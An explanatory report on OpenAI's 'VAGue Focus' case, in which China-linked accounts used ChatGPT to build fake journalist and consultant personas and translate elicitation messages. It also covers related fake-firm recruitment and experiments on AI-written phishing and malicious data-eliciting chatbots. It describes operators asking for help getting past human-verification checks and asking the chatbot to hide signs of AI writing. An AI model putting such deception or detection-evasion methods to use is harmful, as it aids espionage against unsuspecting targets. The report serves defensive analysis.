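# Operation "VAGue Focus": China-linked accounts that used ChatGPT to pose as journalists and consultants and seek intelligence

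## What OpenAI found and who was behind it

Operation "VAGue Focus" is OpenAI's name for a small network of ChatGPT accounts, likely of Chinese origin, whose operators posed as journalists and geopolitical consultants to get information from people in the United States and Europe. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, banned the accounts and described them in its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, published on June 5, 2025, according to the company's announcement page. The report covers ten cases of misuse, and OpenAI judged that four of them, including this one, likely began in China.

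As far as OpenAI could tell, the operators mainly aimed to collect intelligence. They wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese, had it translate their messages into English, and posed as professionals living in Europe or Turkey. Some of the messages offered money, including for classified documents. The operators also used accounts with invented identities to post commentary on world affairs on X.

Nearly everything public about the case comes from a few pages of that one report. OpenAI later published a shorter web version, *Operation "VAGue Focus"* (2025), which omits several details relevant to who the operators were. It doesn't mention the overlap between the fronts' supposed staff, the operators' boast about recruiting intelligence sources, or OpenAI's remark on how small the network was, and it drops the label "likely China-origin". Its subtitle refers to influence activity "targeting critics",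 but neither version describes any such targeting.

### The terms, and what an AI company can see

Social engineering means deceiving people, rather than breaking into machines, to get information or access. Many definitions focus on passwords. The glossary entry *social engineering* from NIST, the US standards agency, also includes a broader definition that fits this case better, in which the deceiver associates with a person to gain their trust.

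The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA, 2021) describes elicitation as a structured way of extracting predetermined information from people who do not realize they are targets. It can look like ordinary conversation or a paid consulting job, and the person answering may never learn who wanted the answers.

An influence operation is a coordinated, deceptive effort to sway public debate, usually through fake accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) adds that the people behind it conceal their identity or intentions. An influence operation tries to reach as many people as possible with a message, while elicitation draws information from one person at a time. The VAGue Focus operators did some of both, and OpenAI listed the case under "Social engineering meets IO" (influence operations).

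OpenAI could see this activity because the operators did part of their work in ChatGPT. A company that runs a chatbot can read what users type and what the model returns. It also holds account details such as email addresses and phone numbers, according to *New Report Shows How China Uses AI to Augment its Online Intelligence Operations* (2025) from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a research institute in Washington. Investigators can then search the open internet for the same text. In this case, they linked the ChatGPT accounts to X accounts whose posts and biographies matched the generated text.

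In its October report on misuse, OpenAI (2025) says it looks at patterns of behavior rather than isolated interactions with a model. This case shows why, because a request to translate a courteous note from a consultant to an economist looks innocent on its own. The note becomes suspicious only when the same group of users is also inventing the consultant's biography and describing the consultancy as a front.

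However, OpenAI often cannot see whether anyone sent a message drafted in ChatGPT, let alone what reply came back. Users' inputs also need care as evidence. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) cautions that scammers' inputs were a primary source of evidence about two scam networks, and that OpenAI could not independently check the claims in those inputs. The same caution applies to much of what follows.

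### The three fronts

The operators wrote as employees of Focus Lens News, BrightWave Media Europe and Visionary Advisory Group (VAG). All three were fronts that existed to hide who was really seeking information.

The operators posed as a news outlet called Focus Lens News. In material they generated and posted online, they described it as an independent organization based in Europe that specialized in analysis and reporting. OpenAI does not name a city or country.

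Visionary Advisory Group (VAG) had the more detailed cover story. Its website, in Turkish and English, described it as a company in Turkey offering professional geopolitical consulting. VAG was also the front that would pay for interviews about US economic and financial policy, according to instructions the operators translated.

OpenAI lists BrightWave Media Europe with the other two and connects X accounts to it, but does not report what business it claimed to be in or where it claimed to be based. Only its name suggests a European media company.

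Several X accounts that claimed to belong to Focus Lens News journalists also listed an affiliation with VAG and linked to its website in their biographies. This looks like a mistake, or at best a way to save effort. Running both fronts is useful if nobody connects them, because a person who ignores one may answer the other. Once the same "journalists" appear at both, anyone who doubts one has a reason to doubt the other. The operators may have thought the overlap would pass because plenty of real analysts write for the press and consult on the side.

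The case for calling these organizations fronts rests on the operators' own descriptions, not on the shared names. According to OpenAI, they described the three entities as fronts for collecting and analyzing intelligence, and claimed that the Focus Lens News branding was a cover for gathering, analyzing and disseminating it. OpenAI does not say what kind of document these descriptions came from or who was supposed to read them, so the operators may have been bragging. Someone selling a service has reason to make a thin website sound like a spy's cover. But the operators' other requests fit the description. They had ChatGPT translate the offers to pay for classified documents, along with messages that seemed designed to extract information from the recipients, and an ordinary news site has no use for either.

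OpenAI coined the name "VAGue Focus", which combines the initials VAG with the "Focus" of Focus Lens News. Most of the cases in the report have similar punning names.

### How good is the evidence for a Chinese origin?

OpenAI published three clues about where the operators were. It may well have had others, such as technical data about the accounts, that it did not publish.

The operators prompted in Chinese. This is good evidence that Chinese was their own language, since they were using false European and Turkish identities and had no other obvious reason to work in it. It is weaker evidence of where they were, because people also write Chinese in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and large communities elsewhere.

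They were also mostly active during business hours in mainland China, which suggests a job rather than a hobby. The hours count heavily against the cover story of a Turkish consultancy, since nine to five in Beijing is four in the morning to noon in Istanbul. But Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, the other most likely places for a Chinese-speaking office, are in the same time zone as the mainland. Together, the two clues make a strong case for a Chinese-speaking workplace in that time zone and a weaker one for the mainland in particular. The main reason to favor the mainland is the subject matter. FDD notes that posing as a geopolitical consultant and asking about US economic policy is an established practice in Chinese intelligence collection.

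The third clue comes from VAG's website, which was in Turkish and English. The drop-down menu on the English version of the "Contact Us" page contained the characters 聯絡, which OpenAI translates as "contact us". The site had no other Chinese text. OpenAI saw this as a trace of Chinese speakers behind a supposedly Turkish company, and it is hard to think of a better explanation.

But 聯絡 is written in Traditional characters, the official form in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau. Mainland China uses Simplified characters and writes the same word as 联络. OpenAI does not discuss the difference, so what follows is an outside observation, not part of its attribution.

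OpenAI has since used this kind of evidence to infer where operators are based. In a case it published in February 2026, the operators claimed to work for a consulting firm in Hong Kong but prompted ChatGPT in Simplified characters, which OpenAI took as a sign that they were really on the mainland. By the same reasoning, VAG's menu would point toward Taiwan, Hong Kong or Macau.

The two Chinese characters in the menu are probably weak evidence of who ran the operation. Operators type their own prompts, but a menu label shows only the choice of whoever last edited the menu, and it could have come from a website template, a plug-in that defaults to Traditional Chinese, or a freelance designer in Taipei. A mistake in an article's wording is more useful evidence. The Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 ran a website on which an article called Germany's "traffic-light coalition"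 the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light. Because that mistake is in the prose itself, it is evidence about whoever wrote the article or the original text it came from.

The script the operators used in their prompts would be more useful evidence, but OpenAI wrote only that the VAGue Focus operators prompted "in Chinese". In a later report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI specified Simplified Chinese for both networks it described. It added that the users had reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because the company does not allow access from China. It published neither detail for VAGue Focus. The Traditional characters therefore do not overturn the attribution, but the menu is weaker evidence of a mainland origin than it first appears.

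OpenAI called the operation "likely China-origin" but did not say who ordered it, and it named no ministry, agency or other part of the Chinese government. Some of the coverage went further. NPR's story on the report, Bond (2025), *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries*, keeps to OpenAI's wording in the text, but the photo caption describes four operations as "likely run by the Chinese government". Elsewhere in OpenAI's report, the company did tie another set of ChatGPT accounts to hacking groups that others had publicly attributed to the Chinese state.

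### Contractors or intelligence officers?

The best evidence on who the operators worked for is a batch of text that resembled marketing material. In it, they claimed to use machine learning, natural language processing (software that analyzes human language) and automated data scraping to find influential voices and topics on social media. They also claimed to run fake social media campaigns and carry out social engineering designed to recruit intelligence sources. OpenAI could not verify these claims. The activity it saw was similar in kind but far smaller in scale than the operators implied.

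Max Lesser, who wrote FDD's brief on the report, concludes that the operators were likely proxies or contractors, not staff of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Lesser bases this on their promotional material, which Lesser thinks they aimed at the Chinese government as their likely client, and on their lack of skill. They asked ChatGPT basic questions about tools for attacking computer networks, which OpenAI thought showed "a low level of expertise". Lesser also points to an earlier case in which, according to FDD, Beijing likely used an internet services firm to build websites for fake consulting companies.

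The marketing material is the better of the two reasons. Intelligence officers do not usually need to advertise, and a list of capabilities full of fashionable technical terms reads as if it were written for a buyer. Bond recalls a similar case that OpenAI reported in February 2025, in which another China-linked operation used OpenAI's tools to write descriptions of a social media monitoring tool that were suitable for sales pitches.

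OpenAI does not say who was meant to read the VAGue Focus material. Lesser infers that the client was the Chinese government, which is reasonable because few other customers would want sources recruited abroad who could speak about US policy. But the operators may have been pitching for work they did not yet have. The material may also have been an internal document rather than a sales pitch, since government offices write flattering accounts of themselves for superiors who control budgets. In "Sneer Review", another likely Chinese operation in the same report, the users drafted what looked like an internal performance review. One of them claimed to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department, which OpenAI could not confirm.

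Lesser overstates the argument from low skill. OpenAI's remark was only about the hacking questions. Persuading a stranger to talk takes different skills from breaking into a network, and an officer who recruits sources for a living might well ask a beginner's question about hacking tools. The fronts shared staff, and Chinese was left on a Turkish company's website. This suggests people who were cutting corners, but they could have been either contractors or badly supervised officials.

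OpenAI had firmer evidence about who was behind "High Five", a campaign of fake comments about Philippine politics described in the same June 2025 report. It connected the campaign to a marketing company, Comm&Sense Inc. The users had written pitches for the campaign alongside ordinary commercial marketing copy, which OpenAI considered consistent with a public relations firm serving several clients. OpenAI reported no ordinary commercial work from the VAGue Focus accounts and named no company behind them.

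The contractor explanation is more likely than not, mainly because of the marketing material. Outsiders can establish little more because OpenAI published only a summary of the prompts. It remains unknown whether the operators had a paying client, whether that client was a national ministry, a provincial office or a middleman, and whether anyone in government knew about the approaches to Americans. OpenAI was more specific about one network in a June 2026 report, judging that the people behind it were likely part of a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The users of the second network in that report wrote like people connected to China's public security system, but OpenAI said it could not establish which institution they belonged to.

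## How the accounts used ChatGPT to approach targets

OpenAI sorted the operators' requests into four workstreams. The operators had ChatGPT write posts and biographies for X accounts, polish correspondence to a US senator, answer questions about hacking tools, and translate messages that seemed meant to get information out of people. Their main aim appears to have been gathering intelligence, but they used ChatGPT mostly for the posts and biographies rather than for outreach.

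### Posts and biographies

ChatGPT wrote the posts and the biographies for the personas that the operators invented for the X accounts, which then published the text. OpenAI reproduces one of these posts, from an account that consistently published the operators' material.

OpenAI thought the posts looked like part of a covert influence operation, but it did not say what they argued. For "Sneer Review", another operation in the same report, it described each subject, including a Taiwanese game that the users attacked. Without similar detail, it is hard to tell whether the VAGue Focus posts promoted Beijing's views or were bland commentary on the news.

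The operators were collecting intelligence but mostly asked ChatGPT for posts, probably because people who get a message from a stranger look at the stranger's profile. An empty profile looks like spam, so a biography and a run of commentary would help an account pass as a working analyst's. The operators may also have been selling posts as a service, since their marketing material advertised fake social media campaigns alongside the recruitment of sources. FDD considers the case notable for combining intelligence gathering with influence, because Chinese operators had used many of the individual tactics before.

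OpenAI also mentions that the accounts used ChatGPT to analyze datasets. It does not say what the datasets contained, and the task does not appear in any of the four workstreams.

### The senator's correspondence and the hacking questions

The operators used ChatGPT to polish and translate correspondence to a US senator about the nomination of an administration official. OpenAI could not confirm that they sent any of it. The company does not name the senator or the nominee, or say whether the correspondence supported the nomination or whose name it was signed with.

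The Senate votes on such nominations, so the operators may have hoped to sway a vote. FDD argues that the correspondence shows they intended to influence a member of Congress, or at least to gather intelligence from one. That is plausible, but OpenAI published neither the text nor a summary, so readers can't tell whether the operators urged the senator to vote no or asked for the office's view of the nominee. They may even have wanted a sample to show a client.

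When the operators asked about hacking, ChatGPT explained the tools only in general terms. OpenAI says the operators could have found every detail in the answers in several public sources. It does not report that they used the answers.

OpenAI reports no malicious link or attachment in the VAGue Focus messages. The questions would matter more if the operators had been sending malware, because a fake interview is a well-known way to deliver it. The FBI's *North Korea Using Social Engineering to Enable Hacking of Think Tanks* (2023), an advisory issued with other US agencies and South Korea, describes North Korean operators who write to an expert in a journalist's name to ask for an interview. The first message has nothing harmful attached, but if the expert agrees, the operators send a questionnaire that contains malicious code.

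### The outreach messages

ChatGPT's part in the outreach was translation, which the users requested regularly, so they had apparently already decided what to ask.

Some of the translated messages appeared on social media as public replies to journalists and researchers. Others read like private messages, and OpenAI did not find them in online searches. Private messages don't show up in such searches, so the operators may still have sent them.

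The operators also translated messages seeking guidance on bulk messaging and getting past human-verification checks on encrypted messaging platforms, so they may have planned outreach well beyond X.

### One approach, step by step

OpenAI did not document any single approach from first contact to payment. It saw a profile and a public reply on X, but it saw the private messages, the interview request and the fee only as text in ChatGPT. The order of the steps is an inference, and so is the idea that one person would go through all of them.

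In a hypothetical case, an economist at an American think tank posts on X about tariffs, and a stranger replies. The stranger's biography lists a job at Focus Lens News and links to VAG's website, and the account has a history of posts about world affairs. This is cold outreach, a message to someone with whom the sender has had no contact. OpenAI published a screenshot of one of the operation's accounts doing this to an unnamed researcher. A public reply is a sensible way to start because many people on X do not accept private messages from strangers.

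If the economist answers, the stranger moves to private messages. For this step, OpenAI had only drafts that resembled such messages, but the move fits a common pattern. *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, a June 2026 bulletin from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), warns about recruitment by China's military intelligence services. It says their officers typically move the conversation to a supposedly more secure platform at some point.

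Axios' *Chinese Communist Party think tank staffer offered to pay for sources* (2020) describes this stage from the target's side. A man calling himself Aaron Shen, who claimed to work for a Communist Party think tank, contacted a reporter on LinkedIn. They chatted about Texas and Peking University, where both had apparently studied. Then Shen complained that he lacked first-hand information, suggested moving to the encrypted app Signal, and promised generous pay for the reporter's sources. He also wanted to know about US thinking on sanctions. The reporter mentioned a meeting with a "former intelligence director" named Krustofsky, after Krusty the Clown in *The Simpsons*, and Shen later asked whether anything interesting had come of it. Nothing connects Shen to VAGue Focus, and it is still unclear who he really worked for.

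In the last step, VAG tells the economist that it wants information about US economic and financial policy and will pay $2,000 an hour for an interview. OpenAI calls the text containing this offer "instructions", a slightly odd word for a message to an economist. Instructions in English could have been meant for a go-between who was to find people to interview, though OpenAI may have used the word loosely. OpenAI had no evidence to confirm that the operators sent the offer to anyone.

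The fee of $2,000 an hour is high but not absurd. Expert networks arrange paid conversations between specialists and clients such as investment firms, and an article on a Harvard website about one of these companies, GLG, mentions experts who command over $1,000 an hour. The fee is generous for espionage through fake firms. According to the Five Eyes bulletin, recruits get between a few hundred and several thousand dollars for a whole written report. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Online Targeting of Current & Former U.S. Government Employees* (2025) lists disproportionately high pay as a warning sign.

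An offer of payment does not mean the sender intends to pay. Reuters' *North Korean Cyber Spies’ New Tactic* (2022) describes an email from a suspected North Korean operator that offered $300 for reviewing a manuscript. James Elliott of Microsoft, whose team tracked the group, told Reuters that the group never paid anyone and never would have intended to. OpenAI does not report any payment by VAG.

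### Offers to buy classified documents

The translated offers to pay for classified documents differ in kind from the $2,000 interview. An economist can sell a Turkish consultancy an hour of opinions about interest rates and see nothing wrong with it, but anyone with access to classified documents knows that no ordinary consultancy buys them.

The offers also imply different targets. A researcher who comments on X usually has no classified documents to sell, so the operators would have needed someone with access, such as an official, soldier or contractor.

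Skilled recruiters usually work up to such a request. In the pattern the Five Eyes bulletin describes, a candidate first writes a trial report on a general subject such as trade or China's relations with another country. The recruiter later explains that the client needs more privileged information, perhaps for more money. By then the candidate has done some work for the firm and may find it harder to refuse.

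The operators may have meant the VAGue Focus offers for someone they had already cultivated in this way. They may equally have planned to approach strangers, which would fit the carelessness of their fronts. OpenAI does not say who the intended recipients were, what documents the operators wanted or how much they would pay. As with the interview fee, it could not confirm that the operators sent the offers.

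### Why pose as a journalist or a consultant?

Journalists and consultants ask strangers questions as part of their jobs. An American economist would wonder why a Chinese official was asking where tariff policy was heading, but would find the same question routine from a reporter. DCSA lists several reasons why people answer: they want to be polite and helpful even to strangers, they like to seem well informed, and they underestimate the value of what they know. The desire to seem well informed is probably stronger than average in people who comment on policy in public.

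Consulting firms also routinely pay experts for their time, whereas many news organizations refuse to pay for interviews, so a "journalist" who offered $2,000 an hour would look suspicious. This may be why the operators ran both kinds of front. A journalist can start a conversation in public, and a consultant can then offer payment. That would also explain the shared affiliations on X, though OpenAI does not say whether this was the operators' reasoning.

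The locations the accounts claimed also helped. NCSC warns that recruiters may appear to belong to a legitimate firm in a "non-alerting country", meaning one that would not put the target on guard. Turkey is a NATO ally, so an American who would ignore a consultancy in Beijing might well reply to one in Turkey.

An intelligence service can have reasons to ask experts for their opinions even when they publish them for free. Elliott's explanation to Reuters concerned North Korea, but it applies more widely. Asking an expert can be quicker than breaking into an email account and reading through the contents. It also gets past security software because the messages contain nothing malicious, and the expert interprets the facts as well as supplying them. Microsoft identified multiple experts on North Korea who had given information to the group, and some analysts sent full reports before they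 realized who was asking.

Those North Korean operators impersonated real people. One wrote to the foreign affairs analyst Daniel DePetris as Jenny Town, the director of the think tank 38 North, and DePetris found out by contacting Town. The VAGue Focus outlets were invented, so a target had no real editor to call. But a busy expert has less reason to answer an unknown outlet like Focus Lens News than a well-known think tank.

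### Who the targets were

The only targets OpenAI identifies are the journalists and researchers who got the public replies, and the senator. It calls the recipients of the private messages "unknown interlocutors". It does not say how many people the operators approached, where they worked, whether any had a security clearance, or whether anyone warned them afterward. The operators' interest in economic and financial policy suggests they approached economists, market analysts and former officials, but that is a guess.

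The accounts posing as journalists also approached real journalists. This was risky, since reporters know how other reporters behave. In April 2026, ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, reported that someone posing as the Taiwanese editor Yi-Shan Chen had asked Kuochun Hung, an executive at the Taiwanese outlet Watchout, for an interview. Hung thought the questions too basic for a senior journalist. Most of the messages came during office hours, and Hung said that real journalists have no time off. The impostor also sent a link whose address ended in a tag showing that it came from ChatGPT.

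That approach belonged to a separate campaign, which *Tall Tales* (Brown, Scott and colleagues, 2026) attributed to Chinese actors. Its main purpose was to steal login details, and no public evidence links it to VAGue Focus.

Journalists are worth the risk of approaching because of the people they know. The Five Eyes bulletin lists them, along with academics and think-tank staff, as people with indirect or peripheral access to government information. Shen asked the Axios reporter for sources by name. Fake consultants also target reporters. ICIJ's *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists* reports that a supposed risk-assessment firm in Singapore offered $300 per article, and that its representative then used a Hong Kong number and a different, Chinese name on WhatsApp. OpenAI does not say whether the VAGue Focus operators wanted journalists' sources or only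 their views.

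## What the operation achieved and what AI added

OpenAI found only nine X accounts and one web domain connected to VAGue Focus. The accounts attracted no significant genuine engagement. Based on how the operators used ChatGPT, OpenAI judged that they had limited success in getting targets to reply. It could not tell whether any targets gave them information.

### Followers and replies

Only the Focus Lens News account had a large following on X, with 17,000 followers. It dates from November 2014, when it had a different name, posted for three days and then went silent until mid-2024. OpenAI considers this pattern typical of hijacked and repurposed accounts, so the follower count is weak evidence of interest in Focus Lens News. Many of the followers may also be fake, since three days of posts seem unlikely to have attracted so many. The count would still have been useful to the operators,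 because a journalist who glanced at the profile would have seen an old account with a sizable audience.

OpenAI does not explain how it inferred that few targets replied. Presumably, it reasoned that operators who needed help writing English would also have needed help with the replies, and that few replies appeared in ChatGPT. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because the operators may have read English better than they wrote it, or translated the replies elsewhere. OpenAI noted in February 2026 that the people it investigates may use different AI models at different points in their work. "Limited success" is also consistent with a few replies.

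### The Breakout Scale

To rate the public posts, OpenAI used a scale from Ben Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (2020), a paper for the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. Outsiders rarely know what an influence operation is trying to achieve, so Nimmo proposed comparing operations by how far their content spreads, which researchers can observe as it happens. The scale has six categories:

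1. The content stays in one community on one platform.
2. It spreads in one community on several platforms, or in several communities on one platform.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media amplify it beyond social media.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

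OpenAI rated the public side of VAGue Focus at the low end of Category 2, which it summarized as activity on multiple platforms with little evidence that real people picked up or widely shared the content. Even that rating may be too high, because OpenAI mentions activity only on X and VAG's own website.

The rating does not measure the success of the attempts to get information, which didn't need an audience, and OpenAI did not apply it to them. If an official had answered a private message with useful information, the operation would have succeeded and its rating would have been the same. Wide attention might even have hurt the operation, since more people would have looked closely at its fronts. OpenAI said it had too little evidence to assess the impact of the social engineering.

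*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper, similarly argues that the scale suits operations that seek to go viral but works poorly for those that don't need wide exposure. The paper quotes the AI company Anthropic, which called in April 2025 for additional ways to evaluate operations built on relationships. For elicitation, obvious measures would be how many targets replied, how long they kept talking and whether they revealed anything not already public. Most of that happens in private messages, where neither OpenAI nor outside researchers can see it.

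"Sneer Review", the likely Chinese operation whose users attacked a Taiwanese game, shows that the ratings are a poor measure of intelligence value. Its two TikTok videos had 25,000 likes between them, and posts by its main X account typically got around 10,000 views. OpenAI placed it at the low end of Category 3 if those figures were genuine, and said it would lower the rating if more evidence emerged that they were fake. OpenAI had good reason to doubt them, because the users generated 220 comments for a video smearing the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch, and TikTok displayed 199 comments on it in total. Sneer Review may have reached far more people than VAGue Focus, but OpenAI reports no attempt by Sneer Review's users to get information from anyone.

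### What ChatGPT contributed

FDD argues that commercial AI tools can increase the speed, scale and possibly the success of Chinese intelligence operations online. There is a good case that ChatGPT sped up VAGue Focus. The operators worked in Chinese, and ChatGPT gave them fluent English on demand, along with biographies and posts for their personas. Without it, they would have needed colleagues with good written English, a hired translator or a cruder translation tool.

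The case that ChatGPT increased the operation's scale or success is much weaker. A few people could run nine X accounts by hand, and few targets seem to have answered. The operators' uses of ChatGPT were not new either, since spies invented biographies and wrote flattering letters long before chatbots. OpenAI describes no new capability in this case. It was more explicit about the Chinese state-linked hackers in the same report, saying it found no evidence that its models gave them novel capabilities.

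Romance-baiting scammers, who befriend victims by text over weeks before steering them into fake investments, use ChatGPT in much the same way. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed insiders from these scams, and all 34 whom they asked about AI said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. The insiders mainly used it to polish drafts, translate, and draft replies from the victim's chat history. The VAGue Focus operators also used it to polish drafts and translate. OpenAI does not mention them drafting replies from chat histories, which fits its view that few targets were writing back.

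### Experiments on AI-written deception

The largest controlled test of AI-written deception among these studies used phishing emails, which trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving up a password. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent harmless versions to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Their software searched the web for each target's email address, read the top five results, wrote a profile and then composed an email to match. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote to 100 people, spending five minutes on research and two minutes on writing for each. Everyone else received a generic email.

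| Type of email | Emails sent | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized, written by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalized, written by a person | 100 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |

The human did best by a wide margin. That group had only 99 delivered emails, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 33 percent, but even the bottom of that range is higher than the AI's rate. AI was cheaper and faster. Each personalized email cost about $0.03 and took 45 seconds of computing, compared with seven minutes of an expert's time.

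Czybik and colleagues say that personalization by AI almost tripled the click rate, but part of that gap comes from differences between the employees who received each kind of email. Employees with no public information online could only get generic emails, and they clicked less often. Among employees who did have public information, between 5.6 and 7.6 percent clicked on the generic AI email, so personalization itself helped less than the reported increase.

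In the same study, about 6 percent of the employees with the most public information clicked on the personalized AI emails, compared with more than 12 percent of the others. The researchers found that when the AI had more material, it paraphrased more and the emails lost concrete detail. These findings are relevant to VAGue Focus because the journalists and policy researchers it approached on X usually have a lot of public information.

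AI compared better with human writers in an earlier experiment. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested phishing emails on 101 people. Of those sent AI-written emails, 54 percent clicked, the same rate as for emails by human experts. A control email got 12 percent. But the experts wrote one email for their whole group of about 25 people, whereas the AI wrote to each person individually. In the German study the human also wrote individually, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies.

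Personal details can also backfire. In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 American workers rated AI-written phishing emails that they knew were simulated. Details that matched a person's job made an email more convincing, while wrong or vague ones raised suspicion. A fake consultant who writes to an economist in fluent English can still raise suspicion by getting such details wrong or keeping them vague.

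All of this differs from slow elicitation. A click takes a second and may be a reflex, whereas an economist who agrees to an interview has days to think, can look up the consultancy and has a reputation to protect. But the economist may also want the fee, and a polite question doesn't look like an attack.

Gressel and colleagues came closer with a week-long experiment. They told 22 volunteers to chat daily with two partners and did not reveal that one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten volunteers (46 percent), and the human partners persuaded four (18 percent). The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI. The difference is striking, but the evidence is weak because the sample was tiny, the volunteers had to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, and the two partners recommended different apps. The human partners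 also had only six hours of training, so they were hardly comparable to professional recruiters.

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested whether chatbots could elicit personal details in a randomized trial with 502 people. More than 90 percent of those who talked to chatbots built for this purpose disclosed some, compared with 24 percent of those given a voluntary form. Chatbots that asked directly got the most data. A version that offered sympathy and shared stories got less, but people considered it less of a privacy risk and were less likely to report giving it false information. An intelligence collector might therefore prefer the sympathetic version. But the participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, and they disclosed facts such as their age and hobbies, which are far easier to share than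 a confidential view of sanctions policy.

These experiments probably understate what AI can do now, because the German team used small models on its own hardware and the others used models well behind those of late 2026. They are also a poor guide to VAGue Focus because ChatGPT only translated the outreach, so the operators did most of the persuading themselves.

### What the operators gave away

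Using ChatGPT also exposed the operators' work to OpenAI. Without the ChatGPT accounts, an investigator would have had only nine X accounts and a Turkish website with a stray Chinese menu label. The $2,000 fee, the offers for classified documents, the letter to the senator and the description of the fronts as cover for intelligence collection are all known from what the operators typed into ChatGPT or generated with it.

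In the June 2025 report, OpenAI makes the same point about a scheme to get remote IT jobs under false identities. Building AI into every step probably made those operators more efficient, but it also "increased their exposure". The Sneer Review users drafted a performance review that described how they ran their operation, and OpenAI could check it against their behavior online. The people behind a later Chinese campaign about American data centers were similarly careless. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), they uploaded a document describing their strategies for influencing public opinion and setting up accounts that would evade detection.

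### Bans, publication and FDD's proposal

OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts and published the case. It reports no other action against VAGue Focus, such as asking X to remove the nine accounts or trying to get the website taken down. In another case in the same report, OpenAI worked with a code-hosting company to remove malicious software.

Banning accounts only modestly hinders an operation. OpenAI believes that the people behind "High Five", the Philippine comment campaign, tried several times to return after they were banned. Publishing the details of VAGue Focus probably did more damage than the ban, because anyone who looks up Visionary Advisory Group can now learn what it was. But operators can set up a new front with little more than a name and a website, and they also read about their mistakes. In October 2025, OpenAI described a scam network that had asked ChatGPT to leave out long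 dashes, which many people online regard as a sign of AI writing.

FDD wants AI companies and the US government to form a formal partnership for sharing information. It argues that the government has many sources of intelligence but cannot see what the companies see, including adversaries' tactics and account details. Law enforcement could use this information to indict people or seize web domains, while the companies suspend accounts. FDD acknowledges that some sharing may already happen, and notes that agencies and companies already work together on other cyber threats.

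VAGue Focus is a case where this could have helped. OpenAI had drafts addressed to people it could not identify, and it had no way to know who had access to secrets. A counterintelligence agency might have recognized a phone number from another case, or warned the recipients.

FDD's brief does not discuss privacy, which is the main objection to a standing channel between AI companies and the government. Real consultants also ask ChatGPT for translations, and some of them work in Chinese. A consultant OpenAI misjudges today loses an account. With a standing channel, that person could also be investigated. Sharing tactics and account identifiers first, and requiring a court order for the conversations, would reduce that risk. The companies also don't keep everything. Francia and colleagues note that OpenAI's default monitoring logs for its API, the service through which other software uses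 its models, may hold content for up to 30 days, and that some organizations can arrange for no retention.

A partnership would also be useless against operators who stop using American chatbots. The day after OpenAI's report came out, the security expert Bruce Schneier predicted in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025) that within a year such operators would run AI models on their own machines, where no company could watch them. This was already practical. The hackers in OpenAI's report had asked for help setting up local models such as DeepSeek, and the German phishing team wrote thousands of emails for roughly $100 on a single graphics processor of the kind available to rent.

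Schneier's one-year timeline for the move to local models has passed, and some operators still use ChatGPT. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI found it "ironic" that the people behind the data-center campaign used American AI to attack American AI, and could not say why they had. Such cases show that the move is incomplete, but they can't show how far it has gone, because OpenAI can only catch operators who still use ChatGPT.

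## Other China-linked recruitment through fake firms

Fake consultants working for Chinese intelligence were approaching Westerners online well before ChatGPT existed. German intelligence reported in 2017 that Beijing had used LinkedIn to target at least 10,000 Germans as potential sources (FDD, 2025). Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean, pleaded guilty in a US court in 2020 to acting as an agent of a foreign power. He had set up a fake consulting company and advertised jobs on LinkedIn and other sites, collecting more than 400 résumés, over 90 percent of them from military and government personnel with security clearances. According to The Washington Times (2020), LinkedIn automatically supplied him with more names, and he told investigators that collecting the contacts "felt almost like an addiction".

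Four disclosures from 2025 and 2026 are the closest comparisons to VAGue Focus. In spring 2025, FDD and Reuters exposed the Smiao network, a Chinese internet services firm and four apparently fake companies that shared its server (Vicens, 2025, *Secretive Chinese network tries to lure fired US federal workers*). In February 2026, OpenAI described "Silver Lining Playbook", an operation whose users wrote as employees of Nimbus Hub Consulting in Hong Kong. The Five Eyes bulletin describes a general pattern and names no particular operation. Reuters covered it on June 3, 2026, in *Chinese spies using online job platforms to recruit*. A week later, the FBI seized 13 website domains of supposed consulting firms and nonprofits, which the Justice Department linked to suspected Chinese agents.

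| | Smiao network | "Silver Lining Playbook" | Five Eyes bulletin | Seized domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover | Consultancies and headhunters in the US, Singapore and Japan | Consultancy in Hong Kong | Consultancies, think tanks and recruitment firms | Consultancies and nonprofits |
| Targets | Former federal workers, AI researchers | State officials, business and finance policy analysts | Clearance holders, military personnel, people with indirect access | Current and former clearance holders |
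| First contact | Job ads | Emails | Job ads | Job ads |
| Offer | Jobs | Paid consulting with bonuses | A few hundred to several thousand dollars per report | "Relatively large" payments for reports |
| Use of AI | Probably website text | Drafting emails; a request for help with face-swapping | None mentioned | Photographs and videos |
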